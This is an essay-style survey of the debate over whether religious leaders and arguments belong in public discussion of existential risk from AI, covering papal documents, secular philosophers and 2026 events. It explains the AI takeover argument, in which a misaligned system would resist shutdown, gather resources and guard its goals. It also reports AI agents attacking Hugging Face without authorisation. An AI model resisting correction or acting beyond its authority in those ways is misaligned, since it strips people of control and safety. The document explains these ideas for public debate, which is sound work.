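# Whether religious voices belong in public debate about existential risk from artificial intelligence

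## What the dispute is about

Religious leaders and organisations have publicly discussed artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2020. More recently, some have begun to discuss existential risk from AI, the possibility that the technology could end human life or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The dispute is over whether faith gives anyone standing to speak on that risk, or whether the subject is a matter for science and risk analysis.

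### The argument that AI could be an existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord counted a permanent collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia alongside extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for extinction, because most people in the AI debate have extinction in mind. A church that warns of machines permanently dominating people is therefore describing an existential risk in Ord's sense, but not in the narrower one.

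Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to catastrophe. In one, people cause it with AI's help. A language model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon, and a team led by Fabio Urbina showed in 2022 that a system built to design medicines could readily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons.

The literature pays more attention to the risk that comes from the AI system's own goals. It is hard to say exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. Designers who give an AI system a goal face the same problem, and alignment is the work of making the system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. If they get the goal slightly wrong, the system would still tend to keep itself running, gather resources and protect its goal from change, because doing so helps it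 achieve almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system able to improve its own design might do so repeatedly, each round making the next one easier, until it became a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good described that possibility in 1965. If people then noticed the fault and tried to switch the system off, it would have reason to resist, and they would probably lose because it would be better at planning and persuasion. This could happen even if the system were not conscious and did not hate anyone.

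Some serious people accept the argument. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 largely to speak freely about the danger, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and also a Nobel laureate, has called for an international body on AI like the one on climate change. Other serious people reject different parts of the argument. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which amounts to denying that a highly capable system would have bad goals. The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that present methods will lead to superintelligence. The Philippine Star's *Pope Leo XIV talks AI* (2026) names him among those who see limits to the current approach.

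Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, makes a different complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. This could be true even if the risk of extinction is real. Part of the complaint is that extinction talk drives hype and investment, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for this. They consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, which is a possible source of bias.

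A series of events in the summer and autumn of 2026 brought the subject into general news. In July a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, without authorisation. In early September a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above ten per cent. *AI takeover*, an article in the British Christian newspaper Evangelicals Now, dates the burst of public concern to that warning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a slower race, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In Britain 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked the Prime Minister to adopt a bill on the security of superintelligence and to seek an international ban on developing it. *Experts*, Gina Christian's 2026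 article for the Catholic agency OSV News, reports that close to 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a request for US government support for an international effort to pace the technology.

The July attack is good evidence that AI agents can act outside their authority and do damage, but much weaker evidence that a system could improve itself until nobody could stop it. The forecast of extinction by runaway AI depends heavily on the second claim.

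By 28 September, Pope Leo XIV had joined an argument among engineers and politicians about the dangers of AI. President Donald Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that he meant to encourage AI and not rein it in. In *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, Nicole Winfield reported for the Associated Press that Trump had called the fear of AI going rogue a "hoax". She also reported that the pope, asked about catastrophic risk on his flight home from France on 28 September, said people should take the experts' concerns seriously.

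### How religious bodies entered the argument

He was not the first religious figure to join. In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican bioethics body, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft and IBM. Jewish and Muslim representatives added their names in January 2023, and leaders of Asian religions did so at Hiroshima in July 2024. The Rome Call is about fairness, transparency and responsibility, and has little to do with extinction. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note on AI that mentions existential risk by name. American evangelical leaders wrote to Trump about the dangers of AI in May 2025, and in October religious figures, scientists and politicians signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The first Summit on Faith and Artificial Intelligence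 met in Rome that autumn, according to Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026). On 5 December Leo XIV received participants in a conference on AI and the environment, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference* (2025).

Religious activity on AI increased in 2026. On 15 May Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) on AI. He presented it ten days later in a speech published by the Holy See Press Office as *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He also set up a Vatican commission on AI that month. On 26 May evangelical, Jewish, Greek Orthodox, Catholic and Latter-day Saint speakers met in Athens for a second summit. On 21 August Leo XIV spoke about AI to an international network of Catholic legislators in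 *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV* (2026), and the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held its own summit that month. The National Association of Evangelicals, an American body, issued a policy statement in early October, according to Tim Higgins, a Wall Street Journal columnist whose piece Mint carried in India.

On 30 October the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute brought AI scientists to the Vatican. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned there that developers were pursuing machines they themselves think might well kill everyone, according to the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa's *Ватиканът събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*. Mint's *US Catholic bishops new AI task force urges regulation, worker protections* reports that in mid-November an AI task force of the US Catholic bishops announced plans to help lobby lawmakers. Later that month the Greek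 newspaper Ta Nea's *Η Αποκάλυψη του Ιωάννη και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Patriarch Kirill, head of the Russian Orthodox Church, had told a council in Moscow that machines might come to regard people as superfluous, and had tied the danger to the end of the world described in the Book of Revelation.

### Who counts as a religious voice

A religious voice is a person or organization that speaks publicly from a faith tradition, whether or not they give religious reasons. Kirill and Leo XIV lead churches, but the term includes many people who do not, and audiences have different reasons to listen to different kinds of speakers.

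Official teaching is the most formal kind of religious voice. An encyclical has an authority for Catholics that the same pope's answers to reporters on an aeroplane lack, even when he says much the same thing in both. Clergy also speak for themselves, and a preacher who sees AI in apocalyptic terms does not necessarily support a pause. Joseph Hutchinson, the 74-year-old pastor of a Baptist church in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150, warned in a sermon on Revelation that "AI wants to be God". But he told Higgins, in the column that Mint carried, that he agrees with Trump that the United States should not slow down and let China get ahead.

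Theologians base their claim to be heard on their scholarship. Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026) reports Samuel's view that AI cannot become conscious as humans are, and that the technology has revived an old urge to play God. His claim about consciousness, even if true, does not refute the argument for existential risk, which depends on what a system can do rather than what it feels.

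Another group is believers who work in AI. Matthew Harvey Sanders runs Longbeard, the firm behind Magisterium AI, a system that answers questions using Catholic teaching. He told Gina Christian that the industry's warnings were reasonable and overdue. Sanders knows the technology, though he also has a business interest in how the Church uses it. Lay campaigns with no church office behind them are another group. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, from the newsletter Letters from Leo, for instance, combined a report of the pope's October address with a request that readers pledge to be "a Pope Leo voter" in the American elections of 3 November.

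Some people are both scientists and religious voices. David Wilkinson, whom Evangelicals Now interviewed about the September warnings, is an astrophysicist at Durham University and a minister. Anyone who wants to leave AI risk to scientists has to decide whether he is speaking as a scientist or as a minister. Two other scientists in the same article are also religious, and both are sceptical about AI takeover. John Wyatt, a research scientist, thinks extinction "overblown" but expects that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, a judgement that an atheist colleague could share. David Watts, a biophysicist, calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on a materialist worldview, which relies on a philosophical premise that many of his colleagues would not accept.

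### What it can mean to belong in the debate

People who argue over whether religious voices "belong" in the debate often mean different things by the word. The least demanding meaning is freedom to speak. Hutchinson can preach about AI without anyone's agreement, as long as the state and other people leave him alone.

Having a platform depends on someone else providing it. Editors, broadcasters and conference organisers have limited room, so each invitation to a bishop is one that an engineer or an economist does not get. Evangelicals Now is serving its own readers when it asks Christian scientists about extinction, but a general news programme that puts a cleric opposite a computer scientist may have to defend that choice to viewers of different faiths and of none.

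A speaker can have the freedom and the platform to talk about the danger without changing anyone's estimate of it. A claim counts as evidence only if it gives the people who assess the risk reason to change their judgement. Albeu's *Patriarch Kirill warns* reports that Kirill pointed out in his speech that AI researchers themselves fear losing control of the technology, which an analyst can check by asking them. He also said that the fulfilment of the prophecies of Revelation appears closer than ever, but an analyst who does not accept the prophecies cannot use that claim to assess the risk.

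The two sides disagree on several points, and one is whether moral claims belong in an assessment of risk. Leo XIV told the scientists on 30 October that a reliable system serving people is worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. He was saying what people should prefer, not making a forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes and endorses the passage in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). On narrower questions, the Catholic Church claims less than its critics might suppose. *Magnifica Humanitas*, in the passage that 24 Chasa quotes, disclaims any final opinion on very concrete matters and welcomes debate among experts.

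In the most demanding sense, belonging in public debate means having a seat where decisions are made, such as a vote in a legislature or a place on a body that licenses AI systems. Lobbying falls short of this. The American bishops can press Congress for rules on AI, but as bishops they have no vote there. In Britain, 26 Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords by right of office and could vote on any superintelligence bill that came before it. A British secularist could consistently go to court to defend a bishop's right to preach against superintelligence and also campaign to remove the bishops from the Lords, because she can accept that a bishop may speak without accepting that his office should give him a vote.

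According to Church News, the sponsor of the Athens summit spoke of galvanising the leaders of the world's six billion people of faith. Someone impressed by that number might want religious bodies in the debate because they represent a large public, while giving no weight to scripture as a guide to what AI will do.

### Three views

The exclusion view is that AI existential risk should be left to science and risk analysis, and that religious faith gives no one standing to speak on it. Someone who holds this view can defend a preacher's legal right to talk about superintelligence and still deny that his faith is a reason for editors, analysts or government ministers to consult him.

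The inclusion view is that religious voices should be heard on existential risk from AI, and that believers should be free to argue from doctrine. Its supporters think that which risks humanity may take, and for what purpose, is partly a moral question.

The conditional view is that religious voices may take part if their reasons can be restated in terms others can assess. A bishop could therefore argue that nobody should build what nobody can control, but could not appeal to a prophecy that can't be restated in this way.

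## The case for leaving AI risk to science and risk analysis

Most arguments for the exclusion view predate the worry about AI. Secular philosophers developed them in disputes over abortion and the place of religion in American public life, so they need some adapting to apply to the risk that AI kills everyone.

### Who holds the view about AI

Much of the writing on the exclusion view as it applies to AI comes from its opponents, who tend not to name anyone who holds it. *Why Popes Can—and Must—Talk About AI (and Other Social Issues)* (2026), from the Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, predicted that many people would ask, "if only unconsciously", why popes do not leave social issues to the experts. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, has described AI enthusiasts laughing at the idea that religion might contribute anything useful to discussions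 of technology. She told the student interviewer Louis Brickell, in *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, that such people are partly drawing on a story in which the West has outgrown religion and partly uneasy about prayer and ritual. This may explain why they hold the view, but it does not show that the view is wrong.

Paul Monk, a fellow of the Rationalist Society of Australia, comes close to arguing that religious voices don't belong in the debate. In Rationale Magazine's *Pope Leo’s Hail Mary on AI* (2026), he asks why anyone but a devout Catholic would read the pope on AI before reading popular science magazines on the subject. He points out that almost all of the 200-plus endnotes in *Magnifica Humanitas* cite earlier Vatican documents, and he thinks Leo XIV should have started from a book such as Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He concludes that the pope offers prayer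 when the world needs policies.

Monk still accepts that the pope can contribute, but thinks he should have dealt with the technology and the arms race first, then added some cautionary remarks from a Catholic point of view. He recommends reading the encyclical as a story that can widen the imagination. But he overstates its lack of policy. Word on Fire quotes a paragraph in which the pope asks for verifiable measures to protect workers' jobs and retraining whenever automation is introduced. That is fairly specific, though it concerns employment rather than extinction.

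Some ordinary readers are blunter. In Scientific American's online discussion *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?*, one commenter dismissed scripture as fiction written by self-ordained experts. Another, an atheist, wrote that every human being has the right to take part and that science alone cannot determine the future. They were discussing how chatbots should answer moral questions, and two comments are very weak evidence of public opinion.

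Counting the people who publish the exclusion view doesn't show how common it is, because someone who thinks the clergy have nothing to add on AI has little reason to write about them. The columnist Satyen K. Bordoloi recalls in *Pope Leo's Surprising AI Awareness and What It Says About Our World* that his first instinct, as an atheist, was to ignore the encyclical. He read it out of curiosity, skipping the parts about doctrine, which he says make up most of the document, and was impressed by the pope's grasp of AI. If he had ignored it, he would have acted on the exclusion view but published nothing that showed it.

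### Whether theologians can judge the risk

Judging whether an AI system might escape human control requires some knowledge of how its developers trained it, how it behaves in tests and how its safeguards fail. Theological training covers none of this. If people need some way to estimate a risk before they have standing to speak on it, then being a bishop gives someone no standing on AI risk, and his warnings deserve the same weight as those of any other well-read amateur.

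The Catholic Church largely accepts the point about training. "We do not possess technical answers," Leo XIV said when he presented the encyclical, according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report on the website of the American bishops' conference (USCCB). He added that the Church did not want to displace people with expertise, and that it brought a wisdom about human beings. Marcus Peter makes a similar concession in *Hot Takes on Pope Leo and AI* (2026), which is more striking because he claims so much for theology. He calls it the queen of the sciences and thinks the final purpose of physics, medicine and economics is judged through it. Yet he grants that when a pope comments on "engineering probabilities" he is giving only his own prudential judgement, which Catholics may weigh for themselves. Those probabilities surely include the probability that AI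 will cause human extinction.

A defender of religious voices therefore has to argue that estimating the risk is only part of the subject. The best witness for this view is Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who spoke at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical. The New Indian Express' *To make AI 'morally good', tech companies are turning to religion* quotes him as telling his hosts, "These are not questions a lab can answer." He said that traditions like theirs had carried such questions for millennia. The article is about teaching chatbots right from wrong, so his remark is weak support for consulting churches about extinction. Olah was not neutral either, since Anthropic said that same month that it had met scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups.

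Someone who holds the exclusion view can agree with Olah that a laboratory cannot answer every question and still think bishops are unnecessary, because moral philosophers study which risks are acceptable and elected legislators have the authority to decide. But this reply weakens the competence argument. Most philosophers and legislators cannot predict how an AI system will behave any better than a bishop can. If they may speak on the moral questions while relying on experts for those predictions, a lack of technical training cannot be the reason to exclude a bishop.

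The argument does give clergy good reason to defer to experts on probability. Leo XIV did roughly that when he told reporters to take the experts' concerns seriously. But deferring is difficult because experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about where the technology is going, and theology doesn't help a layman decide how to weigh their views.

### Whether outsiders can check religious claims

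Risk analysis depends on people finding and removing one another's mistakes. If an engineer claims that a certain model will resist being switched off, her rivals can build the same set-up and run the model. If it complies, she has to explain the result or withdraw the claim. An outsider has no comparable way to check Patriarch Kirill's claim about the prophecies of Revelation. If a mistaken claim based on divine revelation entered the analysis, nobody outside the faith would have a way to remove it.

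Ronald Lindsay gave this argument a philosophical basis in *The Necessity of Secularism* (2014), which he wrote as head of the Center for Inquiry, an American secularist organisation. Lindsay argues that no one can independently verify that a revelation has taken place. Believers cannot show others that a command came from God, and Lindsay thinks that people cannot reliably recognise such a command in the first place. If he is right, revealed doctrine is not a sound basis for morality, and even less so for a forecast.

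One answer is that forecasts of extinction are hard to check too. The Anthropic researcher who gave a figure of more than ten per cent did not get it from an experiment. Extinction would leave nobody to confirm the forecast, and survival for ten years wouldn't refute it, because even a 15 per cent risk makes survival much more likely than extinction.

This answer reduces the difference between forecasters and prophets but doesn't eliminate it. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on smaller claims, and people can test some of them, such as whether AI agents act outside their authority, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did in July, or how much a system contributes to the design of its successor. A forecaster who ignored such results would lose credibility with other forecasters, while a reader of Revelation faces no similar pressure.

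A bigger gap in the testing argument is that nobody can test moral claims this way, whether or not the speaker is religious. No experiment could show that it is wrong to gamble everyone's life for the profit of a few. Lindsay tries to fill the gap with a dilemma from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Either an act is good because God commands it, or God commands it because it is good. In the first case, God could have made cruelty good by commanding it, which few believers accept. In the second, the act is good whether or not God commands it, and people can try to work out what is good without religion. Lindsay considers several religious answers and rejects them all. If he is right, anyone can reason about the moral side of AI risk, and faith gives no special access to it.

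But Lindsay's conclusion is about what makes moral claims true, while the dispute over AI is about who is worth listening to. It is sensible to consult chemists about chemistry even though its facts don't depend on them. Religious traditions might have become good at moral questions through centuries of practice, or they might have spent that time defending errors. The *Euthyphro* puzzle doesn't show which is true, so one has to look at what the traditions say about a given question.

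### What to do when religions disagree

A government minister drafting a bill on superintelligence might ask several religious bodies whether people may ever build it. One says that building it would usurp God's place, and another says that it would be a proper use of God-given abilities. They accept different scriptures, so quoting scripture will not settle the disagreement, and no experiment can. If the minister follows one body, she writes its theology into law, and if she compromises, she adopts a position that none of them holds. On this argument, she would do better to leave doctrine out.

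AI companies faced a version of this problem when deciding how chatbots should handle moral questions. Sam Altman said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. According to The New Indian Express, scholars and believers object that an average misrepresents religious traditions, because they often contradict one another. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, adds that looking for moral principles that can be extracted from any religion treats religion as a rule book. That approach fits the scriptural religions, in practice Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts faiths that are not mainly systems of ethics. A government that consulted religions about extinction would face the same problem, and might hear mostly from the traditions that issue documents.

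Scientists also disagree about AI risk, but they broadly agree on what sort of evidence should change their minds. The comparison with secular ethics is more damaging to the case for excluding religious voices, because philosophers have no agreed way to settle some of their disputes either, and nobody proposes to keep them out of the debate. Someone who gives future generations the same weight as people now alive may think that even a small chance of extinction outweighs enormous benefits today. Someone who cares mainly about the living may accept more risk to cure diseases sooner. Philosophers have argued over this for decades.

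Disagreement is a strong reason not to give any one religion's doctrine authority in law, and an equally strong reason not to give it to one school of philosophy, but it is a poor reason to refuse to listen to either. A government minister who listens might learn that religious bodies with incompatible theologies reach the same practical conclusion, as the Catholic, Jewish and Muslim signatories of the Rome Call did on transparency and responsibility. They might also agree about superintelligence, though the Rome Call does not show that they do.

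### Rorty's conversation-stopper

The American philosopher Richard Rorty, an atheist, argued in his 1994 essay "Religion as Conversation-stopper" that religious reasons damage a discussion even before anyone compares doctrines. Freethought Blogs' *Respect for religion-4* (2007) quotes the essay at length. Rorty was answering Stephen Carter, a law professor who had complained that American law and politics trivialise religious devotion. Carter had remarked that a good way to end a conversation among educated professionals is to say you hold a political position because God wills it. Rorty agreed, but thought the professionals' reaction was reasonable.

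Rorty's reason was that listeners have no useful reply to an appeal to God's will. They can say they don't believe in it and would like to look for shared premises, which Carter considered condescending. Or they can say they are impressed by the speaker's faith, which leaves nothing to discuss. Rorty wanted believers to keep such appeals private in return for religious liberty, an exchange he called the "Jeffersonian compromise". Carter thought it unfair that believers should have to recast their arguments in secular terms. Rorty answered that they only had to leave out the source of their premises, and that atheists already follow the same rule because they can claim no authority for their premises beyond the audience's agreement.

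Under Rorty's rule, a bishop could argue against superintelligence before a parliamentary committee, but he could not say that the story of the Tower of Babel had persuaded him.

Twenty years later Lindsay made much the same demand. He argued that citizens of many faiths and none need a common language for public policy, and that religious language means little to people outside the religion. He also denied that translating their views into it is a burden for believers. They spend most of their lives talking about the ordinary world without mentioning doctrine, and he asked them to do the same when they discuss policy.

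Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religion, replied to Rorty that religious premises need not stop a conversation. The listener can ask what the speaker means, or question how he reads his own scriptures. Someone who disagrees with Kirill could ask which passage of Revelation he has in mind, and why earlier readers who saw it coming true in their own day were mistaken. That would be a real conversation, but it would be about Revelation, and an official deciding whether to license a new AI system would learn nothing from it.

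Rorty partly retreated from his position in "Religion in the Public Square: A Reconsideration" (2003), after criticism from Stout and the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff. He no longer thought that law or custom should stop believers from citing scripture in support of a policy. Instead, he asked all citizens to put off appeals to unarguable first principles, including philosophical ones, for as long as they could. He remained hostile to church hierarchies that claim to give believers authoritative guidance, but objected much less to local congregations.

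Rorty's later position, from 2003, gives little support to anyone who wants to exclude religious voices in particular from the AI debate. On that view, a Baptist pastor who quotes Revelation at a town meeting does nothing wrong, though an encyclical comes from exactly the kind of organisation Rorty distrusted. A philosopher who ends an argument about superintelligence by announcing that only expected value matters has also stopped the conversation. Rorty had never proposed handing such questions to scientists.

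Even Lindsay and the earlier Rorty do not go as far as the exclusion view. They object to religious reasons, but they would let a bishop speak if he translated his reasons into secular terms. Their position is close to the conditional view, which John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas developed in more detail. To reach the exclusion view, one must also claim that the bishop's faith contributes nothing to his argument once he has translated it.

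*Pope Leo on the Ethical Dangers of AI* (2026), a Worden Report blog post about the encyclical, grants that the pope is on firm religious ground when he argues from the Gospel. But he also appeals to human dignity, which matters as much to a humanist as to a believer, and the blogger complains that a church can use this appeal to comment on almost any subject. This suggests a dilemma. People outside the Church cannot assess a reason that depends on the Gospel, while a reason that depends on human dignity is just as good coming from anyone else, so being pope gives him no standing to offer it.

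This is probably the best argument for the exclusion view, because it works even if the question is partly moral. But it assumes that a speaker can contribute only the authority behind a reason. People also contribute by noticing considerations that others have missed, or by pressing ones that others find inconvenient. An argument from dignity can be true whether or not a pope makes it, but somebody has to raise it, and engineers working to a release date may not. Judging whether clergy do this better than other people requires looking at their record.

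### Whether religious voices would politicise the risk

A person could reject all of these arguments and still want churches to stay out of the debate, because people often judge a claim by who is making it. If worrying about extinction became a mark of being a conservative Christian, or a supporter of the pope, people outside the group would have a reason to dismiss the evidence for the risk, and people inside would find the worry hard to give up if the evidence turned the other way. Good decisions about AI depend on people changing their minds as new evidence arrives, perhaps within months. On this argument, a bishop with excellent reasons for concern might still do harm by stating them publicly.

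Religious advocacy could damage the credibility of researchers who take the risk seriously. Critics already call their forecasts a form of religion, and that charge would be easier to make if clergy were making the same forecasts.

The danger is real. In the spring of 2026, Trump and Vice-President JD Vance quarrelled publicly with Leo XIV after he questioned the war on Iran. At the time, he was also said to be preparing a critique of AI. Contending Modernities' *A Tale of Two Cities*, an essay openly hostile to both politicians, describes them as trying to discredit a cultural rival. Anyone who took a side in that quarrel had a reason to like or dislike the encyclical before reading it. By October, *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) was describing religious leaders as a new political risk for AI companies.

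But Higgins also described AI as already polarising, and keeping the clergy quiet would not have changed that, because Trump and the companies' chief executives would still have been arguing about it. Believers also disagree with each other. Hutchinson, the Baptist pastor, opposes a slowdown, while the pope wants people to heed the warnings. Such disagreement within a faith makes it harder for an opinion on AI to become a mark of religious identity.

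The argument that churches should stay silent because they politicise AI risk also applies to many people who are not religious. When Elon Musk endorsed a slower AI race, he brought his own admirers and enemies with him, so anyone who accepts the argument should want him to stay silent too. That is a sensible view about choosing spokespeople, but it doesn't address whether faith gives a person standing.

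### The objection that a church should save souls

Some believers also want their churches to leave AI alone, because they think a church exists to save souls and a pope who writes about machines is neglecting his job. A Catholic can hold this view and still think very highly of religious authority. According to Word on Fire, critics made the same objection in 2015, when Pope Francis wrote an encyclical on the environment and they asked why he was trying to save the planet.

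Leo XIV answers the objection in paragraph 3 of *Magnifica Humanitas* by recalling Leo XIII, whose name he took. When people told Leo XIII that the Church should preach eternal life and not waste energy on worldly matters, he replied, in Leo XIV's summary, that the proclamation of the Gospel cannot overlook the concrete lives of people.

*Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical on capital and labour, is more assertive than the summary. In it, Leo claimed a right to speak about the condition of workers and said that by keeping silent he would seem to neglect his duty. He accepted that rulers, employers and workers also had work to do, but wrote that nobody would find a practical solution without religion and the Church. Later in the encyclical, he denied that the Church was so preoccupied with spiritual concerns that it neglected people's "temporal and earthly interests". He said it wanted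 the poor to rise out of poverty and helped them partly by calling people to virtue.

Leo XIV maintains that the Church has a duty to speak, but he has softened its 1891 claim to be indispensable. According to Word on Fire, he writes that Catholic social teaching does not try to take over the responsibilities of politics, and he recognises the autonomy of earthly realities. A secular reader would find this easier to accept than the 1891 claim.

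His deeper reason is theological. Christians believe that God became human in Jesus, and Leo XIV concludes that the Church must concern itself with human affairs as well as with heaven. Peter argues the same from the Old Testament, where God gives Israel commands about debt, land, labour and courts as well as worship. These are good answers to fellow Christians, who already accept the premises, but they give atheists no reason to listen to the pope and were not meant to. Word on Fire is less persuasive when it suggests that the people who tell the Church to keep out are often those threatened by its demands. That may be true of some companies, but hardly of a devout Catholic who wants more sermons about salvation.

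Extinction raises a difficulty that poverty did not. A believer might say that a church has less reason than anyone else to worry about human extinction, because every soul's eternal fate would still be in God's hands. The obvious reply is that a church can only preach to living people, so if it values that work, it has a reason to want there to be people in the next century.

The comparison with 1891 is also weaker for extinction than for a risk such as job loss. Leo XIII wrote about factory workers whose misery anyone could see. Extinction by AI is a forecast, and informed people dispute it. A duty to attend to people's concrete lives gives the Church a reason to care about the forecast if it is sound, but Catholics who accept that duty still have to ask engineers and risk analysts whether it is sound.

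## The case for giving religious voices a hearing

Supporters of the inclusion view give four main reasons for listening to religious voices on AI: anyone exposed to a risk may speak about it; religious traditions have reasoned for centuries about power, its limits and people's duties to their descendants; clergy reach people whom experts do not; and religious bodies are independent of the companies that build AI. Speakers often fail to distinguish these reasons, although some are much better reasons than others for consulting clergy about extinction.

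### The Vatican presentation of May 2026

Two speakers made much of the case for hearing religious voices at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, when Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* and Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke as his guest. The pope said he was not offering technical answers, but he had a precedent for speaking without them in the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (Leo XIV, 2026) explains that work on the grounds that every great technical power needs moral discernment and public control. He said AI now needed to be "disarmed" too, by which he meant freed from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He did not ask anyone to abandon AI, and he told his audience not to fear it.

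The comparison with nuclear weapons shows how a bishop who could not design a warhead can still have something worth saying about dropping one on a city. It fits AI less well because everyone agrees that a nuclear weapon can destroy a city, while informed people disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Anyone who asks the Church for guidance on superintelligence must therefore first get an estimate of the danger from another source.

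In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical*, Olah (2026) said more bluntly that people who would leave AI to computer scientists like him "are mistaken", partly because of how companies make the technology. Engineers design every part of an aeroplane and understand the physics that acts on it, but AI developers grow their models from a huge stock of human writing and do not fully understand the result. He said that mathematics and programming make this possible, but that religion, philosophy and society at large are more clearly the places to decide what character a model should have and how it ought to interact with the world.

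Olah's point about character is a better reason to consult theologians, because a degree in computer science does not teach anyone how a machine ought to treat people. Theologians understand the models even less than Olah does, so the mystery of how the models work is a poor reason to consult them.

Olah then said he most wanted to hear from the Church on how to share the gains from AI with poor countries if machines displace workers on a very large scale, what it would mean for families to flourish when AI is everywhere, and what to make of internal states in the models that function like joy or fear. He did not include extinction, and his remark that a laboratory cannot answer such questions was about families and work.

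### Whether everyone at risk may speak

Suppose a company wants to build a dam above a town. Only engineers can estimate the chance that it will burst, but the townspeople have a right to speak at the public inquiry because they would drown if it did. Human extinction caused by AI would kill everybody, so by the same reasoning everybody has a right to speak about that risk.

Nineteen faith, belief and civil society leaders relied partly on this argument when they wrote to Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, in autumn 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The group, which was about to launch as the AI Faith and Civil Society Commission, admitted that such leaders might not be experts on AI. But they thought it essential that all parts of society contribute to the principles for governing it, and complained that the summit would include almost nobody from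 civil society beyond several academic institutes. The signatories included Rabbi Harris Bor, Dilwar Hussain of New Horizons in British Islam and the Sikh leader Mohinder Singh Ahluwalia. The National (2023) reported from the commission's launch that December that its members welcomed Britain's new AI Safety Institute but still feared that the government would leave out civil society and minority communities.

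Liam Whitton of Humanists UK, a charity that represents non-religious people, signed the same letter. In Humanists UK's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the charity's policy director, Kathy Riddick, called humanist perspectives "essential" to the safe development of AI. She was making the same claim for atheists that the clergy who signed were making for believers. The argument from exposure supports both claims equally, because it gives people a hearing on the grounds that they are exposed to the risk, whatever their beliefs.

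A supporter might argue that clergy deserve something more because they speak for large numbers of people. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* states that about 84 per cent of the world's population follows a traditional religion. The institute complains that a few people with "extremely unrepresentative beliefs" are making momentous decisions about the future of life. That is a fair complaint about who decides, but it does not show that a bishop represents the members of his church on AI. Nobody chose him for his views on it, and they may well disagree with him. For example, a member of Joseph Hutchinson's Baptist church in South Carolina might not share the pastor's belief that AI fits into the end times. An opinion poll or an elected legislator would be a better guide to what believers want.

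The signatories of the British letter also argued that they should be heard because faith and civil society groups are often the first to notice harm to particular communities. This is plausible for the AI systems that governments already use. An imam might hear that a welfare algorithm is wrongly refusing people's claims long before a minister does. But if a superintelligence escaped control, one congregation would probably not notice the harm before everyone else. The signatories were more worried about surveillance, biased algorithms and risks to children, and wrote that people often overlook these current harms in favour of longer-term ones. They wanted a place at a summit on the most advanced AI partly to broaden its subject.

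A reader in Scientific American's online discussion drew the natural conclusion that all thinkers should take part, but that the opinions of religious ones should not weigh more than those of atheists. Someone who holds the exclusion view could agree, because on this argument a bishop may speak about extinction as a person it would kill, and his faith is irrelevant.

### Centuries of moral reasoning

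One argument for giving faith a role is that religious traditions contain useful knowledge. Dana Humaid Al Marzouqi and Joanna Shields, who organise meetings between religious leaders and AI companies, make this argument in *The AI Wisdom Gap*. They are replying to David DeSteno, a psychologist at Northeastern University, who had argued that religion changes people mainly through physical practices such as fasting and communal prayer, which an AI cannot perform because it has no body. Al Marzouqi and Shields answer that nobody needs to make machines spiritual. They value faith traditions for preserving centuries of moral reasoning, which people can use when they decide what values to build into AI.

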